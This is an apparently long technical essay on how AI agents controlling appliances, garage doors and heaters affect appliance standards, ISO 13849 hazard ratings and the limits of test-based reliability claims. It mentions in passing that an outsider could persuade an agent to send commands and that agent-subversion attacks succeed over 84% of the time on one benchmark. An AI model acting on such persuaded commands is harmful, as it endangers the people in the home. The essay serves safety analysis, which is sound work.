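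The 2024 editions of two Part 2 standards extended subclause 22.51. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2024) added requirements for operating washing machines remotely, and IEC (2024) did the same for ovens in the standard for cookers and hobs. The IEC committee recommends national adoption between one and three years after publication. Europe's electrical standards body was still circulating IEC's washing-machine text as a draft in September 2025.

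Australia and New Zealand have gone further. Their regulators share the Electrical Equipment Safety System (EESS), whose *Clothes washing machine Certificate expiry date* (2026) attributes new rules to incidents in which children climbed into washing machines and a cycle started or restarted with the child inside. Standards Australia's *Protecting kids* (2024) identifies a child's entrapment in Christchurch in 2021 as the catalyst. Consumer NZ reports that new front-loading machines in New Zealand should comply from 28 June 2026, or a year later if they come from a place where the regulator has approved an extension.

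According to EESS's *Washing machines with front opening door* (2026), starting a front-opening washing machine with a drum of more than 60 litres and a door more than 200 mm across must take two independent actions on different parts of the control panel, within 60 seconds of each other. Miele told Consumer NZ that its new machines require the user to press "delay start" before the start button works, and that opening the door resets the sequence.

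For a remote start, someone closes the door and then sets the machine to remote mode by hand, which counts as the first action. The door must be locked in this mode. The remote command can be the second action, but the machine must not start remotely unless the command arrives within 60 seconds. If the cycle starts in time and then pauses, a remote command may resume it as long as the door has not unlocked or opened.

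An agent that plans to wash at 3 a.m., when electricity is cheap, therefore can't wait until then to send the start command. It could start the cycle within the minute, pause it, and resume at 3 a.m. This would still serve the rule's purpose, because the door would stay locked and nobody could climb in.

### Annex U and the network connection

According to IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020), the sixth edition of IEC 60335-1 introduced Annex U to deal with unauthorised access and failed transmissions over public networks. The presenter of *Cybersecurity Requirements for Household Appliances* (2024), a webinar by the certification company CSA Group, counts local area networks and Bluetooth as public networks, but excludes near-field and infra-red links and closed systems that cannot connect to a wider network.

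*IEC 60335-1, Ed. 6, Annex U*, by the testing company UL Solutions, describes the annex's requirements for connected appliances. Remote access involves three checks. Identification establishes which user or device is requesting access, for example through an account name. Authentication verifies that identity, with a password or digital certificate, for instance. Authorisation then determines whether the user or device may proceed. CSA Group explains that authorisation can also determine which actions they may take, from reading an oven's status to starting it. The appliance must use cryptography during authentication and afterwards, but the manufacturer may choose the method.

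Network software must also be separate from the rest of the appliance's software, so that a corrupted message can't overwrite the temperature limit. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2025), an amendment to the sixth edition, defines this separation in more detail. The two parts may exchange data only through defined interfaces. A manufacturer can put them on two processors, or on one processor with separate routines, dedicated memory and checks on timing and errors.

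Controls on the appliance must also take priority over network commands, so someone who turns an oven off by hand overrides a command from an app. Safe operation must not depend on the remote connection. An oven that loses Wi-Fi while cooking has to be as safe as one that never had Wi-Fi.

Under this last rule, an agent may decide when and how an oven runs, but the oven has to be safe without it. A design that relied on the agent to switch the oven off when it overheated would break the rule, because the oven would lose that protection whenever the connection dropped.

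The annex's coverage has gaps. The sixth edition applies only together with a Part 2 written for it, so an oven certified under an older Part 2 may have none of these checks. UL Solutions also lists an exemption for appliances whose compliance with the standard doesn't depend on software, while CSA Group's presenter says the exemption covers safety software that has already passed its tests. UL's version fits the annex better, since the annex is meant to stop network access from undermining protection that software provides. Under that version, though, an oven protected entirely by mechanical devices may be exempt from the annex's access rules, even though a stranger who reaches its network interface could still turn it on. The access control may then have to come from other laws and standards on connected products.

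### An agent in charge of an oven and a washing machine

If an agent can send commands to an oven and a washing machine built to the 2024 editions of the standards, the appliances' built-in protections would guard against many of its mistakes and many faults that happen while it is in charge.

| What goes wrong | Protection in the appliance | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps calling for heat | The oven must stay safe even with its heating relay stuck closed | Burnt food, and smoke from it |
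| The agent forgets that the oven is on | The oven needs a running time before it starts | The agent sets the wrong running time |
| The network fails after the oven starts | Safe operation can't depend on the connection | Nobody receives a message about the fault |
| An outsider sends a command | Identification, authentication and authorisation | The outsider persuades the agent to send it |
| The agent starts a wash with the door open | The door must be closed and locked for remote operation | Something living is already inside |
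| A water valve sticks open | The electrical insulation must withstand an overflow | A wet floor |

The first row relies on a test that IEC introduced in its 2006 amendment. Testers run the appliance with its relay contacts short-circuited, as if they had welded together. No command can keep the element on longer than a welded relay would, so a safeguard that passes this test also protects the oven from an agent that keeps commanding heat.

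Washing machines go through comparable tests. To check for overheating, testers run the programme that makes the machine hottest three times, with four-minute breaks between runs. The glass on the front may get at most 51 °C warmer than the room. An agent that always picked the hottest programme would stay close to these test conditions. Testers also hold a water valve open for 15 minutes after the machine first overflows, unless something stops the inflow sooner, and then check the electrical insulation. This test is meant to protect people from shock, not to prevent flooding.

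Some of these tests are designed for the pace at which people use the machine. The door lock has to withstand 10,000 openings and closings, 6,000 of them with the lock operating under power. A family that washes once a day would take over 16 years to reach 6,000. If a machine accepted unlimited remote starts and released the door after each cancelled cycle, an agent stuck in a loop could operate the lock once a minute and reach 6,000 in 100 hours.

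### A valid command at the wrong moment

None of the three access checks in Annex U tests whether a command is sensible. An agent with permission to use the oven passes all three when it sets the oven to 200 °C for 40 minutes, an ordinary setting that no cut-out should prevent. If someone has left a plastic chopping board inside, it could give off toxic smoke or start a fire, and the oven may have no sensor that can detect the board.

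The manufacturer could limit the damage by giving the agent its own identity with fewer rights than the owner's. This only works if the agent uses that identity, but many owners would find it easier to let the agent log in as them. The oven would then accept any command from the agent that it accepts from the owner.

The IEC did consider objects near an appliance in its 2006 amendment, which covers appliances that electrical interference might switch on while they are off or in standby. These appliances must either stay off or run without a dangerous malfunction. A note explains that unintended operation can be unsafe because people leave flammable material on heating appliances, or objects beside motorised ones that they don't expect to start. The note describes the chopping board problem fairly well, but the test doesn't cover starts that the agent commands, because it only guards against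 uncommanded ones.

The manual setting in subclause 22.51 gives some protection because the person who turns on remote mode can look inside, but how much depends on how long the setting lasts. The general rule in the 2006 text has no time limit, so under that rule alone an owner could enable remote mode on Monday, a visitor could put the board in the oven on Tuesday, and an agent could start it on Wednesday. The 60-second limit for washing machines in Australia and New Zealand removes most of this delay.

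An agent that reacts at once can weaken even the two-action start, which is meant to make it harder for a child to set the machine going. UL Standards & Engagement's *Mitigating Hazards to Small Children from Front-Loading Washers and Dryers* (2021) describes the accident as one in which a sibling or an unsuspecting adult runs the machine with a small child inside. If an agent sends the start command whenever the machine enters remote mode, it supplies the second action, so a sibling needs only to close the door and press one button. The machine still satisfies the rule as EESS explains it, because a remote start may count as the second action. An agent that waited for a new request from an adult would preserve more of the rule's purpose.

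IEC 60335-1 generally doesn't cover children playing with an appliance, or people who can't use one safely without supervision or instruction. The 2006 amendment addressed both cases by requiring the instruction manual to call for supervision by a responsible person. But when an agent starts an oven remotely, that person may be at work and unaware that the oven is on, even if the manufacturer has complied fully with the standard.

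Regulators can add requirements when a new kind of movement appears. Some microwave ovens, for example, now have motorized doors. The relevant standard doesn't always identify every risk, so EESS's *Equipment with driven door draw retractable parts or the like* (2026) tells certifiers to check whether such parts could trap or injure the user, using tests adapted from another appliance's standard. Because these tests apply to the moving part, they protect a toddler's fingers whether a parent or an agent closes the door.

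A similar test for the agent would be harder to write, because the agent is not part of the appliance and can change while the appliance stays the same. Under IEC's interpretation sheet, a manufacturer that modifies software must repeat the evaluation if the change could affect the tests of the protective circuits. The company that supplies the agent's model can replace the model overnight without changing the oven's certificate or software class.

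## How agent control changes a hazard rating

A hazard rating describes a machine in use, so it includes assumptions about the people nearby and what they can do when something goes wrong. A designer who rated a garage door ten years ago probably assumed that whoever pressed the button could see the door. If an AI agent now closes it, that assumption may be false, even though the door, motor and certificate have not changed.

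### Which inputs move

The worst harm a device can do usually stays the same when an agent takes control, because it depends on physical properties such as weight, force and temperature. The exception is a severity rating that was set lower because an operator was present. If an analyst rated an injury as slight because the person at the controls would let go of the button in time, the severity goes up when an agent replaces that person.

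Agent control often changes how frequently a machine is used. A family might open its garage four times a day, while an agent could open it for every parcel and again to let out warm air. ISO 13849's exposure factor depends on how often people are in the danger zone, not how often the machine moves, so a busier door can keep its F1 rating. But each extra movement is another chance for the door to hit someone if its protective stop fails. Agent control can also reduce exposure. A technician may stand beside a laboratory robot all day, but an agent can run the same robot overnight behind a locked door, with nobody in reach.

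The chance of avoiding harm tends to change most. A person at the controls can look before pressing the button and release it if someone shouts. Anyone in the machine's path can see the operator reach for it. When an agent controls the machine, it may start for no visible reason while the owner is in another town.

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for language models that help engineers with documents and designs. It compares a model's autonomy to controllability, the impact of a wrong output to severity, and the frequency or scale of the model's use to exposure. At the "guided" level of autonomy, a person confirms each action before it happens, and at the highest level nobody does.

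An agent's level of autonomy over a machine is an imperfect guide to controllability. Avoiding harm depends on whether someone can see the danger and act in time, which may have little to do with who approved the command. For example, someone who confirms every command from a phone at work has full authority over the garage door but can't see the child behind the car.

### A garage door on the ISO 13849 graph

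Suppose a family house has a motorised garage door with a safety function that stops and reverses the door when it meets an obstacle. The door is heavy enough to crush a child, so severity is S2. People walk under it only a few times a day, so exposure is F1. Someone who closes the door from a wall switch can see the opening and stop it, so avoidance is P1. The graph leads to PL c.

The family then lets an agent close the door whenever everyone's phone has left the house. The door is as heavy as before and people walk under it as often, but nobody is watching, and a neighbour's child who ducks in after a ball gets no warning. The avoidance rating becomes P2, so the stop function now needs PL d.

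| How the door closes | Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person presses a switch beside the door | S2 | F1 | P1 | PL c |
| An agent closes it with nobody watching | S2 | F1 | P2 | PL d |
| An agent closes the door of a shared garage, where someone passes every few minutes | S2 | F2 | P2 | PL e |

Moving from PL c to PL d cuts the highest permitted rate of dangerous failure by two-thirds, from one in 38 years of running to one in 114. A stop function that barely met PL c would need better parts or a different design.

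Many people already close their garage doors by remote control as they drive away, without looking back. P1 was never justified for those doors, and their stop function needed PL d before an agent controlled them. An analyst who compares the agent with an ideal operator will therefore exaggerate the effect of agent control.

A designer may also be able to keep P1 by using a motor slow enough to justify it without anyone at the switch. A sounder that the door's own controller runs before every movement would also help, though a toddler may not understand the warning. Under IFA's rule on normal program behaviour, instructing the agent to check a camera first would not count.

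### When the agent does nothing

People also prevent harm by switching things on. *From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban et al., 2026) checks a simulated home with seven devices against ten rules. Four of the rules require a device to be running under certain conditions. For example, the heater must be on when someone is at home and the temperature is below a threshold, given as 16 °C in the prompt to the model. An agent can break that rule by doing nothing, perhaps because its service is down or it is waiting for a reply from someone who is asleep.

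A heater therefore needs one rating for overheating and another for failing to heat. Suppose the only person in the house is bedridden and it is winter. Severity is S2 because the cold could kill, exposure is F2 because the person is always there, and avoidance is P2 because they can't reach the heater. The result is PL e, though this is only a rough guide because the graph was designed for machinery. For someone who can get up and turn a dial, it would be PL d.

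A suitable safety function might be a plain thermostat that turns the heating on below 12 °C whatever the agent does. An analyst who looked only for harmful commands would miss the need for it, so the analysis should also cover what happens if each command never arrives, arrives late or stops too soon.

### Harmless devices that are dangerous together

In a bedroom with a motorised vent, a motorised window and a gas heater that has no flue, someone might ask an agent to warm the room and stop the draught. The agent could then turn on the heater, close the vent and shut the window. Each command is ordinary, but together they can let carbon monoxide build up and kill anyone asleep in the room.

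Rating the devices one at a time would probably miss the danger of running a gas heater without ventilation. The heater is acceptable in a ventilated room, and an analyst would likely treat the vent as a comfort feature rather than a safety device. Only one of the ten rules that Li and colleagues used forbids two devices from running together, and it covers the heater and the air conditioning. None requires ventilation while the heater is on. That may be fine for an electric heater, but a household that reused the rules with a gas heater would have no protection against running it with the vent closed.

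Seven on/off devices have 21 possible pairs and 128 combined states, and each new device doubles the number of states. An analyst can shorten the work by grouping devices that affect the same air, water, electrical circuit or floor space, then looking for the worst state of each group. A vent that can create a carbon monoxide hazard when closed would get that hazard's severity rating.

Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, argue that agents don't naturally consider the combined effect of their actions. For example, several tasks that are innocent on their own might together make up a cyberattack. They propose that an agent work through the combined consequences of its plan before and after acting. Their paper offers arguments and examples but no measurements, and later models may be better at this. The hazard rating shouldn't depend on whether they are,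 because an analyst assumes that the wrong combination of actions occurs and then asks how much harm it could do.

### The same command for a different person

Rachman and colleagues imagine a scene in a care home in 2036 that begins with the request "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." If the water is too hot, a healthy adult will get out with sore skin, but a frail resident may not feel the heat in time, or may be unable to get out without help, and could die of the burns.

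The tap, the command and the water temperature are the same in both cases, but on the ISO 13849 graph the first case is S1 and P1 and the second is S2 and P2. The ratings are three levels apart however often people use the bath, at PL a and PL d with low exposure, or PL b and PL e with high exposure.

Context can also include where objects are and what is inside them. A robotics project at Carnegie Mellon University contrasts pouring water into a cup with pouring it near a power outlet, and lifting a closed box with lifting an open container with something in it. The agent may not know which situation it is in, because a camera can't always show whether a lid is loose.

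An analyst should therefore rate a command for the worst situation that could reasonably occur, unless something other than the agent rules that situation out. The lower rating for the bath may be right in a house with two healthy adults, but it is no longer right once an elderly parent moves in, even if the plumbing and software stay the same.

### One error in many buildings

The ISO 13849 risk graph rates one machine at a time. This works for relays, which wear out at different times, but copies of the same AI model controlling different machines can all make the same mistake at once.

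Suppose a model update causes an agent to close garage doors in 100,000 homes at 8 a.m., and someone is under the door in one of every 1,000 homes. The obstacle sensors then have to protect 100 people at about the same time. If one sensor in 100 fails, the expected number of injuries is one. The same number of mistakes spread over a year would also cause one injury on average, but the supplier might learn of the problem and withdraw the update before most of the mistakes happened.

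Some harm is possible only when an agent controls many devices. If an agent turned on a 2-kilowatt heater in each of 100,000 homes at once, the extra demand would be 200 megawatts, which could overload parts of an electricity network. No single heater could do that, so the severity is higher for all the homes together than for any one of them.

An agent that controls many devices can send them all the same wrong command. Otten and colleagues come close to covering this when they compare exposure to the scale of a model's use, but F2, the highest exposure rating on the ISO 13849 graph, applies equally to one busy machine and to 100,000 of them. The agent's supplier would need to rate the whole group separately, based on how many devices could receive the same wrong command before anyone could stop it. Sending an update to 1% of homes first would reduce that number from 100,000 to 1,000.

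### How reliably people and models rate hazards

Analysts will have to rate more situations if they consider combinations, users and scale, and they may want a language model to help. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models rate hazards under ISO 26262, the road vehicle safety standard. It used 3,000 cases that certified safety engineers had analysed for industrial projects. In every case, a car produces drive force when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speeds and people nearby vary.

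Wu and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 of the cases. They gave each model three solved examples and ran it with two prompts, one plain and one asking it to write out its reasoning, which made 18 set-ups. Each model first described the hazard, then rated severity, exposure, controllability and the resulting ASIL.

They scored the ratings by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each level. A level's F1 score combines the share of the model's answers at that level that were right with the share of true cases it found. A rare level counts as much as a common one, and a perfect score is 1. For comparison, they wrote a program with a few fixed rules, such as rating severity S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved.

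| Rating | Best model's macro-F1 | Fixed rules' macro-F1 | Set-ups that the fixed rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

GPT-5.5 with the plain prompt had the best ASIL score. The models did worst on controllability, the vehicle standard's version of avoidance and therefore the factor that agent control changes most. In one case, a car was slowing at 40 km/h with someone crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers judged that nearly all drivers could avoid a collision (C1), which gave ASIL B. The model rated it C3, which gave ASIL D, apparently because it based the rating on how bad a collision would be and did not account for the distance.

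That error was on the cautious side, but many others understated the hazard. With the plain prompt, the models rated 14.9% of the cases that deserved an ASIL as only QM. The figure rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues asked for written reasoning. The benchmark covers a single malfunction, and later models may do better. But a household or factory that let one of these models decide when its own agent needed stronger safeguards would often have chosen safeguards that were too weak.

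A model may be more useful for suggesting hazards than for grading them. The models in SAFARI almost always identified who was at risk, but their descriptions of how the accident would unfold matched the engineers' poorly. In *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS describes its tool, which splits the work into stages. An engineer corrects the model's description of the system, the model proposes hazards, and the engineer removes duplicates and irrelevant items. The tool then estimates the factors and calculates a SIL.

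Human ratings vary too. Two engineers reviewed each SAFARI case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. That figure probably overstates how often analysts agree when they start from scratch, because the two reviewers had trained together on difficult examples and were checking an analysis that other engineers had already written. It also includes agreement on the descriptions, not just the ratings. Disagreement about a single factor can change the level, as with Lundteigen's circular saw, where one reading of the exposure rule gives PL c and another gives PL d.

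### The pilots Boeing assumed

Avoidance ratings predict what people will do in an emergency, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how such a prediction can fail. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that moved the stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

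NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how Boeing had rated an unwanted activation. Aviation has four classes of failure: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Boeing chose "major" for normal flight, on the basis of four assumptions:

- Pilots would easily recognise the movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without a special procedure.
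- Countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would immediately adjust the stabilizer to relieve the force on the control column.
- Pilots would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing used them for all its models. The severity class therefore depended on the crew, whereas ISO 13849 rates the possibility of avoiding harm separately from its severity. The class then influenced the design, because a major failure was allowed up to once in 100,000 flight hours but a hazardous one only once in 10 million. Meeting the stricter limit generally requires two sensors, and MCAS took its reading from only one.

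Boeing had tested the assumptions with pilots in a simulator. According to the NTSB, the tests reproduced the stabilizer's movement but not the sensor fault that might cause it. On the real flights, that fault also made the captain's control column shake continuously and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Lion Air crew had to counter MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes, and did not fully counter the last few activations. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They switched off the stabilizer's motor and landed safely, but took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to reach that solution.

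Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. The original design could move the stabilizer by 0.6° at a time, and the final one by 2.5°. The stabilizer could move 4.2° in the nose-down direction, so reaching the limit would have taken seven uncorrected activations with the original design and took two with the final one.

After revising MCAS in March 2016, Boeing had pilots evaluate the hazard again in a simulator, and the rating remained "major". Accounts differ on whether any of the tests included the full 2.5°. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessments as the design changed. It also found that Boeing had not adequately reviewed its assumptions or identified the extra work the changes might create for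 the crew.

AIN's news article *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020) reports that the FAA's flight test staff knew MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers told investigators from the US Transportation Department's Inspector General that they did not know. The Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concludes that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that its limitations led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS.

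A second hazard rating is of little use if it repeats the assumptions behind the first. MCAS, on the Boeing 737 MAX, was conventional software rather than an AI agent, but the people expected to correct it were trained pilots at the controls. Someone whose garage door starts to close without warning has no training and may have no controls within reach, so a designer has even less reason to assume they will respond quickly and correctly.

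### Changes that call for a new rating

A rating needs another look when a change affects one of its factors or an assumption behind them. For agents, these are the most likely changes:

| Change | What it can affect |
|---|---|
| The agent gains a new actuator, a wider range, more speed or permission to repeat a command | Severity and avoidance |
| People stop watching the equipment, or watch it from somewhere else | Avoidance |
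| A child, a frail person or someone else with different needs starts to use the place | Severity, exposure and avoidance |
| A new device shares air, water, power or floor space with an existing one | Combined hazards |
| A task that a person used to do now depends on the agent | Harm from failure to act |
| The same agent spreads to many more buildings | Harm from one error on a large scale |
| An accident or near miss shows that people don't respond as expected | The assumption behind the avoidance rating |

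A new model does not appear in the table because it doesn't necessarily change any of the three factors on the ISO 13849 graph. The garage door is just as heavy and just as unattended after the update. If the original rating didn't rely on the agent behaving well, it still holds. If an analyst had lowered the rating because the old model was careful, they would have to justify that again for every update, which is a good reason not to lower it on that basis. A new model can, however, change the SIL required under IEC 61508, because that calculation starts from an accident frequency that depends partly on how often wrong commands occur.

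Changes to tools are easy to overlook. Bellay and colleagues imagine a tool labelled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon without the agent's knowledge. A more likely case is a tool called "ventilate" that used to run a fan and now opens a skylight. The agent's instructions and the tool's name haven't changed, but the skylight's motor can trap a hand.

Each rating can come with a written list of its assumptions, for instance that an adult can see the door and that no one in the house is bedridden. Whoever changes the agent or its tools can then check the change against the list. Re-rating everything after each prompt edit would be impractical, since developers may edit prompts every week.

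Small changes can still accumulate until the rating is wrong. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA's process for modified aircraft dealt well with individual changes but not with their cumulative effects, and recommended evaluating every change as part of the whole aircraft, including its crew. An agent that gains one tool a month presents the same problem. The reviewer should compare the present set-up with the one the analyst last rated, because month-to-month comparisons might never show a difference large enough to cause concern.

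## Why a model's error rate is not an integrity level

When a function needs SIL 2, a developer may offer to meet the requirement by testing the agent. If the agent sends one wrong command in 1,000 test requests, its error rate is 0.001. That is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 in the PFD column, so the agent seems to qualify for one of the two levels.

But the PFD column is for safety functions that respond to a hazard, and the test measured mistakes in ordinary work. An agent that issues commands all day belongs in the hourly column. At 50 commands a day, with one in 1,000 wrong, it sends a wrong command about every 20 days, or 0.002 times an hour. That is about 200 times the limit for SIL 1, the lowest level, which is 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour. Many wrong commands are harmless, but if only one in 100 could hurt someone, the rate would still be about twice the limit.

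Much better agents would have the same difficulty. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), sent to a US government standards centre in March, estimated that autonomous work in critical infrastructure will probably need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and said that no agent at the time came close. At 99.999% and 50 commands a day, an agent would make one error every five and a half years, but SIL 1 requires at least 11 years between dangerous failures.

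The 0.001 figure is also uncertain. If the true error probability were 0.0047, a tester would still see at most one error in 1,000 trials about 5% of the time. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the probability is at most 0.0047, a limit far too high for SIL 3.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

The arithmetic is simplest when the tester sees no failures at all. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

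(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher p would give the clean run less than a 5% chance, so the tester can be 95% confident that p is below this bound. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For equipment that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), and the bound on λ is about 3/T.

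| Claim at 95% confidence | Upper limit of | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻² per demand | SIL 2 | 299 trials |
| Below 10⁻³ per demand | SIL 3 | 2,995 trials |
| Below 10⁻⁶ per hour | SIL 2 | 3 million hours (342 years) |
| Below 10⁻⁷ per hour | SIL 3 | 30 million hours (3,420 years) |

Each trial in the first two rows has to be a real demand on the safety function. If the agent's job is to switch off an overheating heater, the tester needs 3,000 episodes of overheating for the second row, and time without overheating doesn't count. That is harder than running 3,000 ordinary requests, which a laboratory could do in an afternoon. A single failure raises the number of trials for the 10⁻³ claim to about 4,700.

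### The argument from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 used this kind of calculation to ask whether anyone could show that the software in aircraft and other critical systems was reliable enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treat a program as either right or wrong about a given input. Because inputs arrive unpredictably, so do the wrong answers. A failure rate therefore describes a program together with its mix of inputs. If the program fails on each input with probability p and receives K inputs an hour, its chance of failing within t hours is

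1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

Butler and Finelli considered a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers would wait about ten billion hours on average to see one failure, which is more than a million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten testing enough to make the reliability target for aircraft practical. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

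Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine a tester's earlier beliefs with new evidence. A tester with no earlier opinion who has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failure should give it this chance of running for another t hours:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is one half. Testing improves reliability more slowly as it continues, because testers find the common faults early and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In the failure records of a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times.

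Both papers concern extreme reliability requirements, and neither rules out modest reliability claims. Littlewood and Strigini accept that testers can often predict software reliability accurately at ordinary levels. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently but that testers can run quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the one-in-a-billion target takes only 1.32 years. Butler and Finelli exclude this case because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second.

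Many agents do fit the exception. An agent that sends one command a day and must stay below 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour must have fewer than 2.4 dangerous failures per million commands, so the tester needs 1.25 million clean trials. If each trial takes ten seconds, 1,000 simulations running in parallel would finish in three and a half hours, although something would also have to judge whether each command was right. Running that many trials is feasible for such an agent, but making them fit the assumptions behind the formula is harder.

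### Whether the tests resemble real use

The formula assumes that the tester draws cases at random from the situations the agent will meet. Suppose 1% of a household's requests give temperatures in Fahrenheit, the tests contain none of these, and the agent gets every one of them wrong. The true error rate is at least 1%, whether the tester ran 3,000 trials without an error or 3 million. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert reliability measured in one environment into a figure for another.

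Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that agents lack three things that a classical reliability figure requires:

- There is no settled meaning of failure, since an agent may reach the right result by unsafe steps.
- There is no fixed mix of demands, because people can ask for anything and the agent may come across any web page or tool.
- The operating conditions keep shifting as the surrounding software, data and users change.

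In experiments, most of the models coped well when a tool timed out or returned an error, but several did noticeably worse when the same instruction was worded differently. Testing with requests all written in the same style therefore covers only a small part of real use.

An agent with a narrow job is easier to test realistically. For example, a laboratory could replay last year's requests to its robot. But those records would contain few situations in which a wrong command injures someone, because such situations are rare, so the tester would have to invent them and guess how often they occur. Ready-made tests offer little help so far. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) leaves out robotics and real-time control because mature ways of evaluating them don't yet exist.

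### Trials that share a cause

A tester might reach 3,000 runs by giving the agent 30 tasks 100 times each. If success depends mostly on the task, those runs provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 0.095. That is about 95 times as high as the bound for 3,000 independent trials.

Errors within a long task can depend on each other too. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared short and long tasks over 23,392 runs with ten models. If each stretch of work failed independently, the success rate on a task four times as long would be the short task's rate raised to the fourth power. The open model Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% for long ones, but its actual rate was only 22.2%. The ten models together averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, well above the 34% that the formula gives for their short-task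 average. Some models evidently did much better on long tasks than the formula predicts, so multiplying the success rates of single steps is unreliable and can give an estimate that is too high or too low.

*Position* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on safety guarantees for agents, lists estimating bounds from runs that are not independent among the open problems.

### Updates and attackers

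The formula also assumes that every trial tests the same system. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long period without failures after the repair can restore confidence. Replacing the model is a far larger change than a repair. Researchers at Princeton University warned that suppliers update models often, that an update can change how reliably an agent behaves without changing its average score, and that newer models are not always more reliable.

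A supplier that replaced its model every two months would have 1,460 hours with each one, so collecting the 30 million hours in the table would take about 20,500 installations with the same model, prompt and tools. The count would restart at zero with each new model unless the supplier could show that the old evidence still applied.

Random testing also assumes that nobody is looking for the inputs on which the agent fails. An input that turns up once in ten million ordinary requests hardly affects the measured error rate, but an attacker who finds it can send it every day, and the agent may fail nearly every time. Bensalem and colleagues cite success rates above 84% for attacks in the Agent Security Bench, a set of tests that try to subvert agents. Ordinary trials, however many, give no information about an attacker's success rate, so a claim based on them has to exclude attacks or rely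 on something else to keep attackers out.

### Why temperature zero does not make commands correct

A developer might instead try to remove the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how often the software around a model picks something other than the most probable next piece of text. At zero, the software always picks the most probable one.

Setting the temperature to zero helps only when the most probable answer is right. The earlier model gets "75 degrees" wrong in three runs out of 100. Suppose it also misreads "make it 75, like at Grandma's" in 60 out of 100. At temperature zero, it would get the first request right every time and the second wrong every time. If a household used both phrases equally often, the error rate would rise from 31.5% to 50%. The fault would be easier to find, because it would appear whenever anyone used the second phrase,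 but it would do more harm until someone fixed it.

Setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't make its outputs perfectly repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues did this wherever a model allowed it and still saw variation between runs. They attribute this to rounding in the computer's arithmetic, the number of requests a server handles together, and the order in which its processors do the work. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had no adjustable temperature setting.

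When a model gives nearly the same output each time it receives a request, a tester should not count 100 runs of that request as 100 tests, because they provide hardly more evidence about correctness than one run.

### How consistently agents repeat a task

Researchers measured repeatability in several ways during 2026. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, five times per task. One set had 165 general research tasks, and the other had 26 airline customer service tasks whose answer keys other researchers had checked. If p is the share of an agent's five attempts at a task that succeeded, its outcome consistency on that task is

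(2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five.

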